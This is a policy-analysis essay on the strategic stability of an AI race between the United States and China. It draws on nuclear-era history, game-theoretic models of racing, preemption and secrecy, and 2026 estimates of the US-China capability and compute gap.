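Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a government may risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The crisis is better evidence that a government may take that risk than that it would do so for this reason. McNamara told Kennedy's advisers that the missiles would not change the strategic balance at all, although the Joint Chiefs disagreed. Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow against putting such weapons in Cuba, and he also feared for American credibility, especially over Berlin. A crisis over AI could likewise become dangerous even if neither side thought the other was about to win the race.

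The years of parity were calmer. By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting strategic arms, neither had a meaningful advantage. Before then, they had confronted each other twice over Berlin and also over Cuba. Afterwards, they came closest to war in October 1973, when the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to the Middle East and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. That confrontation ended within about a day.

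But more than parity had changed. The two governments had a hotline by 1963 and an agreement on Berlin by 1971. Most importantly, both had submarines and protected missiles that would survive a surprise attack. In Ellsberg's terms, this made striking first almost as bad as being struck. If the value of striking first falls from 60 to 5 in the earlier example, the critical risk rises from 40 to 95 percent, so a government would strike only if it was almost certain of being attacked.

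A state doesn't need as many weapons as its rival to have this protection. China kept a few hundred warheads at most for decades while the United States had tens of thousands, and neither attacked the other. Parity did not prevent fear in 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer led the Soviet Union to put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. The Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States by then, but it was worried about new American missiles that could reach their targets within minutes, although historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

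Nuclear equals can still fight, as India and Pakistan did. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and the two countries fought a war around Kargil that killed at least several hundred soldiers. Neither used nuclear weapons, and India kept its forces on its own side of the line. Nuclear weapons seem to have limited the war, but they may also have encouraged Pakistan to think it could get away with the incursion.

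### Does superiority win crises?

Matthew Kroenig thinks more warheads help even when both sides can retaliate. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he describes a crisis as a contest in which each side keeps raising the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. A state with more weapons would suffer less in such a war, so it can accept more risk.

A simple rule shows the logic. If winning the dispute is worth *W* and a nuclear war would cost *D*, a state can accept a risk of war of up to

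$$r^{*} = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

With *W* at 10 and *D* at 100, the limit is 9 percent. If superiority reduces one side's *D* to 60, its limit rises to 14 percent, and the weaker side should give way first.

Kroenig used 20 crises between nuclear states to test whether nuclear superiority helps a state win. He counted each pair of opponents once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The side with more warheads won 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the side with fewer.

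Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time, and other states 32 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for making demands, because using them to seize territory would do the attacker so much harm that few opponents believe the threat. They also found that threats were no more likely to succeed when the state making them had a larger arsenal than its opponent.

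The two studies partly address different questions, because Kroenig looks only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, while most targets in the other study had none. Selection also affects both studies, since an opponent that fears a nuclear state may give way before any explicit threat, and the easiest successes then go uncounted. Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it seems, because his 52 observations are 26 pairs, each counted once from either side. The stronger side won in 14 pairs and the weaker side in 4, so they would have been equal if five of the stronger side's wins had gone the other way.

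The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to identify the cause of even one victory. The United States had more nuclear warheads, but it also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and it gave up its missiles in Turkey. Any one of these could explain much of the outcome.

For AI, the dispute matters more for how each side behaves than for who wins. If Kroenig is right, a clear leader can push harder in a crisis, which is good for the leader but not necessarily for peace. The danger is greater if the leader believes Kroenig and the trailing side believes Sechser and Fuhrmann, because each then expects the other to back down.

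### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked such a programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two sides had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. Like enmity in the AI models, these factors concern how threatening the rival seems. However, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and several of the attacks happened during wars that began for other reasons.

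Preemptive wars are much rarer. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked at more than sixty wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began mainly because one side expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter thinks governments often hold back because striking first would hurt them politically. In October 1973, for example, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria would attack, but refused to strike first because she might then lose American support.

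Schelling's spiral of fear therefore seems to start few wars by itself. It could still be dangerous, since even one nuclear war would be catastrophic, but its rarity as a sole cause suggests that preventive motives deserve closer study. They appear in several of the cases above and in many historians' accounts of both world wars.

Iran is the most recent example. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists, and the United States bombed three of the sites. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a weapon, though American intelligence agencies had judged a few months earlier that Iran was not building one. The Pentagon estimated the strikes had delayed the programme by one to two years. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war against Iran again.

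In these attacks, far stronger states struck a weaker one. Israel is widely believed to have the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East, so the strikes fit Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly may be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one. The second war began eight months after the first, which shows the limits of an attack that only buys time. Iran could also still do damage, and it bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

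The target's ability to retaliate can matter more than the size of the power gap. In 1994, the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea was as outmatched as Iran and probably had no usable bomb, but its artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause enormous casualties. The United States negotiated instead. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and no country has bombed its programme since.

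### How AI differs

Both leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons, so a conflict between them would look more like the Soviet threat to China in 1969 than the attacks on Iran. That is a strong reason to expect restraint. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects this restraint to survive AGI because a defender can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, while an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is wrong, the reassuring cases lose much of their value, because fear of retaliation was a large part of the reason for restraint in most of them.

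Trailing states may also respond to AI in a way that makes nuclear deterrence less safe. Rendall and colleagues note that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, as they did to the Soviet Union, which built a "dead hand" system to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Such a system makes a first strike less attractive but a false alarm more dangerous. A lopsided AI race could therefore become riskier even if the trailing side never considered attacking.

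Once a country can destroy its rival's cities after being attacked, more warheads add little to its security, which is why China could accept a vast gap for decades. AI may have no equivalent point at which a trailing country has enough. If each advance makes the leader stronger in every field, a stable lopsided race is much less likely than the nuclear record suggests. Such a race remains quite possible if the trailing country's nuclear weapons already protect what it cares about most, or if AI systems of a certain quality are good enough for its own defence.

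An AI race could also move faster. The United States had four years as the only nuclear power and about two more decades of clear superiority, so both sides had time to learn from crises that could have ended much worse. If an AI lead opened or closed within a year, governments would have to learn similar lessons during their first crisis. Faster change also strengthens the preventive motive, as in Powell's model, so the restraint of 1950 and 1964 is weaker evidence about a fast AI race than about a slow one.

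An attack on an AI programme might be much less visible than bombing a reactor. Mueller points out that a state can't easily deter attacks by threatening punishment if it doesn't know who carried them out, and it may not be sure who was behind a cyberattack or sabotage. Kennedy's and Johnson's officials worried about how the world would see an unprovoked air strike on China. A government that expected to stay anonymous would worry less, so sabotage may be more common than the nuclear record suggests. Whether it led to war would depend on how much damage it did and whether the victim blamed the right country.

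Finally, the bomb was dangerous mainly if a government chose to use it, whereas an AI system might cause a disaster against its owner's wishes. A trailing state could therefore have reason to stop even a leader it doesn't regard as hostile, so the low hostility that helped Britain accept America's rise is less reassuring for AI. But the same danger gives the leader a reason to stop too. Washington couldn't appeal to a comparable shared danger with Moscow in 1963, because a Chinese bomb threatened the two countries unequally, while an AI that nobody could control would threaten everyone.

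## Can rivals tell how close they are, and does it matter?

A government decides whether to race, pause or attack based on how large it believes the gap is. In the first example of the attack rule, the trailing side attacks a clear leader but holds back in a close race. If it mistakes a close race for a lopsided one, it attacks a rival it could still have beaten. If it mistakes a lopsided race for a close one, it leaves a clear leader alone, so misjudging the gap can also prevent an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if their beliefs are wrong.

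### How wide is the gap now?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was about three months behind the best public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first public closed model to match the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier.

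The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. It would have grown to 93 days over the next 29 days even if neither model changed, because this measure adds a day to the lag every day until the next release. The method also doesn't strictly compare countries. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind, and a Chinese company might have a better model that it keeps closed or hasn't released.

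Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives lags for several abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover hacking, the second using the institute's own tests. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, some of them private. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gives a Chinese estimate in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and the writer Dan Wang gives an American one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

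| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| China Daily (Zhang) | Chinese and American models | 2–3 |
| Raschka | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 |
| Freedom Frequency (Wang) | Leading laboratories | 6–9 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
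| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |

The private tests are probably a fairer guide than the public ones, since developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. The measured gap also depends on the type of ability tested. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, ranked third in the world on a general index in July. But British and American government testers examined its hacking skills that month, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

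Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, produced a much smaller number. According to China Daily, it put the performance gap at around 3 percent after a Chinese release in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But nobody can convert a percentage gap on an index into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. The size of the gap also depends on the test, since models get similar scores if few questions are hard enough to separate them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the leader on the index that Raschka used, while Kimi K3's hacking score was 58 percent below the American average.

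Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth by mid-September (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on one index, second to a model with 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

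The gap in computing power is far wider and steadier. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1, and Wang puts it at about 7 to 1. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

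The United States' large advantage in chips gives it a lead of only months, partly because American companies divide the chips among themselves. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the lead depends on how much computing power goes into a single project. China could therefore catch up, or even take the lead, by pooling its chips better than the United States does. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart.

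### What public tests miss

Public tests can't measure models that companies keep to themselves. Suppose an American company uses its best model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waits one month. If the American model comes out three months before the Chinese one, the real gap is six months. Fudenberg and Koh found that such delays also make mutual restraint harder.

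The tests also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run, or how soon its armed forces will use them. If the leader releases a model three months before its rival releases an equivalent one, but takes 24 months to put it into service while the rival takes 12, the leader's forces will get it nine months later than the rival's. A report from JPMorganChase similarly warns that governments may overlook slow-moving parts of the competition if they concentrate on the fast-moving ones. The leader does benefit from having more chips. Parrack thinks the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China even if the two countries' models were equally good.

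A model can also be dangerous while well behind the frontier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It built them from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. A government with such a model may not need the best one to threaten a rival.

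Finally, knowing the current gap doesn't tell rivals whether it will grow. As AI takes over more of the research, adding chips increasingly has the same effect as adding researchers. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power might make research about 1.9 times as fast, if the two laboratories' models are equally capable. If that lasted a year, a three-month lead would grow to nearly 14 months, counted in months of progress at the follower's speed. But a rival might suddenly erase the lead by stealing the model, and Parrack doubts that American laboratories are on course to stop a determined state from doing so.

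Governments can therefore reach very different conclusions about how close the race is. Some experts thought in late 2022 that the United States was at least three years ahead of China. By July 2026, its lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." An American official could see the chips as a reason to feel secure or Kimi's ranking as a reason to feel threatened.

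### When is it safer to know?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, races are often more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) say this result depends on two extreme assumptions: the side with the higher score always wins, and only the winner's safety matters. Their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is an early version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

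Emery and colleagues keep the trade-off between safety and performance but let luck affect who wins. Suppose side 1 is ahead by *D* in capability, and the two sides choose safety levels *s*₁ and *s*₂. With a common formula for contests of this kind, side 1 wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(D - s_1 + s_2)}}$$

where *m* is decisiveness and *e* is the mathematical constant. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' model.

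Take the case in which each side thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and only the winner's safety matters. Side 1 then wants to make *p* × *s*₁ as large as possible. A little more safety raises the chance that its victory is a safe one but lowers the chance of winning. The two effects balance when

$$s_1 = \frac{1}{m(1-p)}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{1}{mp}$$

with complete safety, 1, as the upper limit. Solving these equations together gives the following chances of disaster:

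| Decisiveness (*m*) | Level rivals | Lead of 0.4 | Lead of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% | 20% |

Between level rivals, the danger rises steadily with decisiveness, because cutting corners improves a side's chance of winning more when the race is more decisive. Emery and colleagues find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most conditions. One exception is a lead of 0.8, where the race is safer at unlimited decisiveness than at 10 because the reckless trailing side can no longer win by luck. When decisiveness is low, a tie is safest, because level rivals take full precautions, while a side that is behind still cuts some corners and sometimes wins.

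Information has opposite effects in decisive and indecisive races. To see this in a small example, suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong side is 0.8 ahead of a weak one. The average chances of disaster are:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Neither side knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | 13% | 30% | 37% |

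At a decisiveness of 4, making capabilities public does the most harm when both sides are strong. If each side knows only its own strength, it takes considerable care because its rival may well be weak, and the risk is 16 percent. The risk rises to 50 percent when they learn that they are equally strong. At a decisiveness of 2, making capabilities public helps when both sides are weak. Without that information, each cuts corners in case its rival is strong, which creates a 15 percent risk. Both take full precautions once they know they are equally weak.

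Emery and colleagues' fuller model has many levels of capability. When these levels are public, some rivals discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile, while others discover that they are close and start cutting corners. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge.

The second assumption matters too. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk depends on the loser. This is because losers tend to be weaker sides that have cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to leave safety work to others when safety depends on everyone's efforts.

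This favours openness among AI companies. They sell to many customers and copy one another, so a lead of a few weeks is rarely decisive. It is less clear that two governments should reveal that they are exactly tied if both believe the first to build superintelligence will win everything.

Uncertainty can also keep a side racing against a rival that is far behind. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the American government to delay until his team had done more calculations. Germany had not built a working reactor, but the United States didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb. Emery and colleagues think this is partly why the United States went ahead.

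### Hidden programmes and mistaken wars

Secrecy also affects whether states attack. In the simplest versions of Fearon's and Powell's arguments, power shifts regardless of what anyone decides, but a state usually has to choose to build a new weapon. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). A rival that can see the investment can deter it by threatening a preventive attack. War becomes possible when a state can hide what it is building. The state may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion.

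Suppose a weak state could spend 10 to build a weapon that would let it take 40 from a stronger rival. If the rival attacked, it would destroy the weapon, but it would lose 20 and the weak state would lose 30. If the rival can see the work, it will attack, because losing 20 is better than losing 40. The weak state would then lose 40 in total, including the 10 it spent on the weapon, so it doesn't build.

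If the rival cannot see whether the weak state has built anything, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. The weak state would build if it knew the rival would never attack, but the rival would have no reason to attack if it knew the weak state never built. In equilibrium, the weak state builds half the time and the rival attacks three quarters of the time, so half of the attacks hit a state that has built nothing.

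This gets worse when the rival loses less by attacking. If an attack sets the rival back only 10, the weak state builds a quarter of the time, and three quarters of the attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their model and illustrate it with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched over weapons programmes that Iraq was not running.

Better intelligence can restore peace even when it is far from perfect. Suppose the rival detects the work with probability *d* and attacks only if it detects it. Building is then worth 40(1 − *d*) − 30*d* − 10 to the weak state, which is negative once *d* is above 43 percent. The weak state then stops building, and its rival has no reason to attack without evidence.

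Cottier and Bye could study the Chinese data centre in satellite pictures, but such pictures don't show whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design cyberweapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to both sides' military and economic secrets. They would like leading states and companies to agree on ways to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as distinct hardware.

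The United States and China also differ from the pair in the example because both have nuclear weapons. If an attack would hurt the attacker more than the power shift it prevents, the threat to attack isn't credible, and the other state can build openly. The argument fits covert sabotage better, since sabotage would hurt the attacker much less. Mistaken sabotage of an AI project is therefore more likely than a mistaken war, unless the sabotage escalates.

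### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s, many Americans believed the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in bombers when it was far ahead. In July 1955, the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bombers over an air show near Moscow, apparently sending some past the crowd more than once. American observers counted far more than existed. The US Air Force soon expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred within a few years, and Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. The Soviet Union ended the decade with fewer than 200 long-range bombers, while the United States had more than 1,500 bombers in its strategic forces.

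From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found few of the new bombers. But the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, the following year, and American fears shifted from bombers to missiles. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, but he would not reveal the secret flights to support his view, and Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

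The false gap did not lead the United States to attack. Americans who believed in it mostly thought they could catch up, so they spent more. Some of the spending had dangerous effects. In December 1957, NATO agreed to station American missiles in Europe, and the missiles sent to Turkey were later part of the bargaining over Cuba.

Once the United States learned that it was well ahead, striking first became more tempting. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen sketched a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range forces, which now looked weak enough to destroy. Kennedy did not order it. A month later, his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how large the American lead was. His statement ended Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength, and some historians think it helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba. The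 crisis over those missiles, the most dangerous of the Cold War, came a year after accurate information had shown both governments that the race was lopsided.

The people who misjudged the gap had interests at stake. The Air Force, which gave some of the highest estimates, stood to gain bombers and missiles. AI companies also have reason to exaggerate how close the race is. An American lab that warns of a close Chinese rival may receive more support and less regulation, while a Chinese lab attracts customers by seeming close to the frontier.

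### Is the long approach the dangerous part?

Kreps argues for a fast, visible advance to AGI to avoid the dangers of a long "pre-AGI zone", in which governments would know little about each other's abilities or intentions. They would have some ways to manage the risk, but Kreps thinks a shorter, more transparent race would also give them a shared understanding of the dangers. AGI itself might then improve predictions and reduce misunderstandings.

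Brundage sees speed itself as the hazard. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, and to make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier. Competition discourages the slow, careful work of writing rules for such systems. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

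The missile gap partly supports Kreps, since four years of uncertainty led to wasteful spending and risky deployments. A shorter period of uncertainty also leaves less time for mistakes. If the chance of a serious miscalculation is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one during a four-year approach to AGI is about 19 percent. A one-year approach is safer only if its risk is below that.

Rivals would find it harder to tell how close they are if AI sped up research. At today's pace, misjudging a rival's position by three months means missing three months of progress. If AI-driven research did a year's work in that time, the same error would mean missing a year of progress, and governments would have less time to correct it. In Powell's model, a faster shift in power is also more likely to cause war.

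Kreps's argument also ties transparency to speed, though the two needn't go together. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely, even after AGI arrives. It probably would, since a company in a hurry has more to lose by showing rivals its methods. Satellites ended the missile gap without either country having to build missiles faster. Outside evaluators able to track research in both countries' leading laboratories might do the same for AI, though neither government has much reason to admit them if it expects their findings to expose a weakness.

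## How much do the answers depend on the size of the prize?

Most of the examples so far kept the prize fixed and changed the gap. If the prize changes instead, several of the results reverse.

In the model of a contest between unequal sides, two evenly matched rivals each spend 25 on a prize of 100. If one side's effort is nine times as effective as the other's, each spends only 9. Spending is proportional to the prize, so if the prize triples to 300, the unequal rivals each spend 27 and race slightly harder than the evenly matched pair did for the smaller prize.

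The attack rule works similarly. Suppose the trailing side would lose 100 if defeated and 25 by attacking. It attacks a clear leader but not a close rival, because attacking the close rival gains it only 20. If it thinks it would lose 200 if defeated, that gain rises to 40, and it attacks the close rival too. An attack becomes worthwhile once the loss from defeat is above 62.5 against a clear leader, 125 against a close rival and 625 against an overwhelming leader. A government can therefore cross the threshold just by coming to believe that defeat would be worse, even if the gap stays the same.

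Experts disagree far more about the prize than about the gap. Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in late 2026 were between two and ten months. Estimates of the prize range from a modest commercial advantage to permanent control of the world.

### Four outcomes for two rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, varies the prize and the gap in the same model. Two states try to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to make its system safe. There is a 15 percent chance of a disaster that harms both states if the winner raced, and no chance of one if the winner paused.

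A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster costs each state *C*. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0, the loser does as well as the winner, and if *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. The capability gap between the leader and its rival is *Δ*, and a state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability. When technological uncertainty, *σ*, is low, the state with the higher total capability nearly always wins, so *σ* is the inverse of decisiveness.

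Suppose first that the rival pauses. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, which is worth *W* for each extra win. But 15 percent of its victories now turn from a gain of 1 into a loss of *C*. Write *s* for the safety level of a state that races, here 0.85, *q* for the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *e* for the mathematical constant. The state prefers to pause if

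$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1$$

If the rival races, the condition is

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)q - 1$$

With *σ* at 0.1, the right-hand sides are about 5.2*Wq* − 1 and 19.7*Wq* − 1. A state must fear disaster much more to pause alone than to pause together with its rival, because it gives up far more of its chance of winning when it pauses alone.

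These conditions produce four situations. In "safe harmony", both states pause. In "preemption", both race, each to keep the other from winning, but neither attacks the other. In "trust", they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other, as in Schelling's basic example. In "subversion", the leader pauses and the trailing state races. The table shows which costs of disaster lead to each situation when *σ* is 0.1.

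| Gap | Winner's advantage | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | Below 1.7 | 1.7–2.7 | Never | Above 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Below 0.6 | Never | 0.6–2.2 | Above 2.2 |

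Roussel and colleagues write that preemption dominates near parity. This is true in the sense that level rivals may end up racing at any cost of disaster up to 8.9, compared with 1.4 at a gap of 0.2. If a state level with its rival paused alone, its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 18 percent. A leader that is 0.2 ahead could pause alone and still have a 62 percent chance.

But level rivals can also pause together once the cost is above 1.6. Rivals with a gap of 0.1 can do so only above 2.8, because the trailing state has more reason to race against a rival that pauses. Racing is therefore hardest to avoid when the gap is small, and the result depends most on trust when the rivals are level.

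Subversion requires a gap of at least 0.13, whatever the size of the winner's advantage. That gap is almost as much as a state gains by racing while its rival pauses, so a leader with this gap can pause and still have nearly an even chance of winning. At a gap of 0.2, a trailing state that races against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

The overall risk of disaster is then about 6 percent, well below the 15 percent risk when both states race. At a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses no matter how small the cost is, and the risk is at most about 3 percent. Lopsided races look safer here than in Stafford and colleagues' model because a trailing state that races and loses does no harm.

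### When the winner takes less

Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers every threshold for 1 + *C* by 30 percent. If the cost of disaster is 1 and the winner takes everything, both states race at all three gaps in the table. When the advantage is 0.7, evenly matched rivals may pause together, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead pauses even though its rival doesn't. If the cost is 3 and the gap is 0.2, the same reduction makes the trailing state pause too.

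*W* and *C* affect the states' choices only through *W*/(1 + *C*). This ratio is enmity as Armstrong and colleagues define it, the harm from losing divided by the harm from a disaster. Level rivals can pause together when enmity is below 0.39, and they always do when it is below 0.10. A large prize therefore makes a race likely only if the prize is large compared with the harm from a disaster.

Uncertainty also helps, because racing is less attractive when the extra speed may not decide the outcome. If *σ* doubles to 0.2 and the winner takes everything, the two thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

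Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to public opinion surveys, warnings from leading researchers, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit in Britain. But governments have also come to value winning more. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

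The model measures the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win, so a government that comes to value winning twice as much behaves as if disaster were half as bad. If the relative harm falls from 2 to 1 in a winner-takes-all race, evenly matched rivals that might have paused together can now only race. Greater fear of disaster therefore helps only if it grows faster than the value governments place on winning.

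### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a disaster that hurts everyone may not slow a race at all. Two states are able to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost of *I*, and its system works safely with probability *π*. If it works, it creates a value of *V*, of which the other state receives a share *S*. If it fails, each state loses *D*. The expected payoffs are

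$$\text{First: } (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{Second: } S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The loss from a disaster is the same whether or not a state is first, so it cancels out of the difference between the two payoffs, (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. Only the prize, its division, the chance of success and the cost of deployment affect whether a state wants to be first. The table shows an example in which *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and the winner takes everything.

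| Value of AGI | Each state's loss in a disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Gain from being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | −10 | −40 | 30 |
| 50 | 400 | −50 | −80 | 30 |
| 150 | 200 | 70 | −40 | 110 |

In the first row, a state expects to lose 10 by deploying but does it anyway, because it expects to lose 40 if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region". If a disaster would cause a loss of 200, the region covers any AGI worth between 12.5 and 62.5. If the loss would be 400, the region extends up to 112.5. The worse disaster doesn't make either state more willing to deploy, but it means that they would expect to lose from more of the deployments they were going to make anyway.

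A worse disaster can make a state keener to go first if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Both states can think this, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a state gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of working safely and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster is worth −200, letting the rival go first is now worth −60 instead of −40, so the gain from being first rises from 30 to 50. If a disaster is worth −400, the gain rises to 70. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and thinks it helps explain why leaders of several AI companies say they must stay at the frontier to keep AI safe.

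*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose steady or accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to *x*. If either or both accelerate, each country loses *c*, which represents the risk of disaster.

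Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 percent. A country's payoff is then:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop steadily | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 25, accelerating alone no longer pays. Both countries can then develop steadily, although they may still both accelerate if they don't trust each other. The boundary is at

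$$c = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

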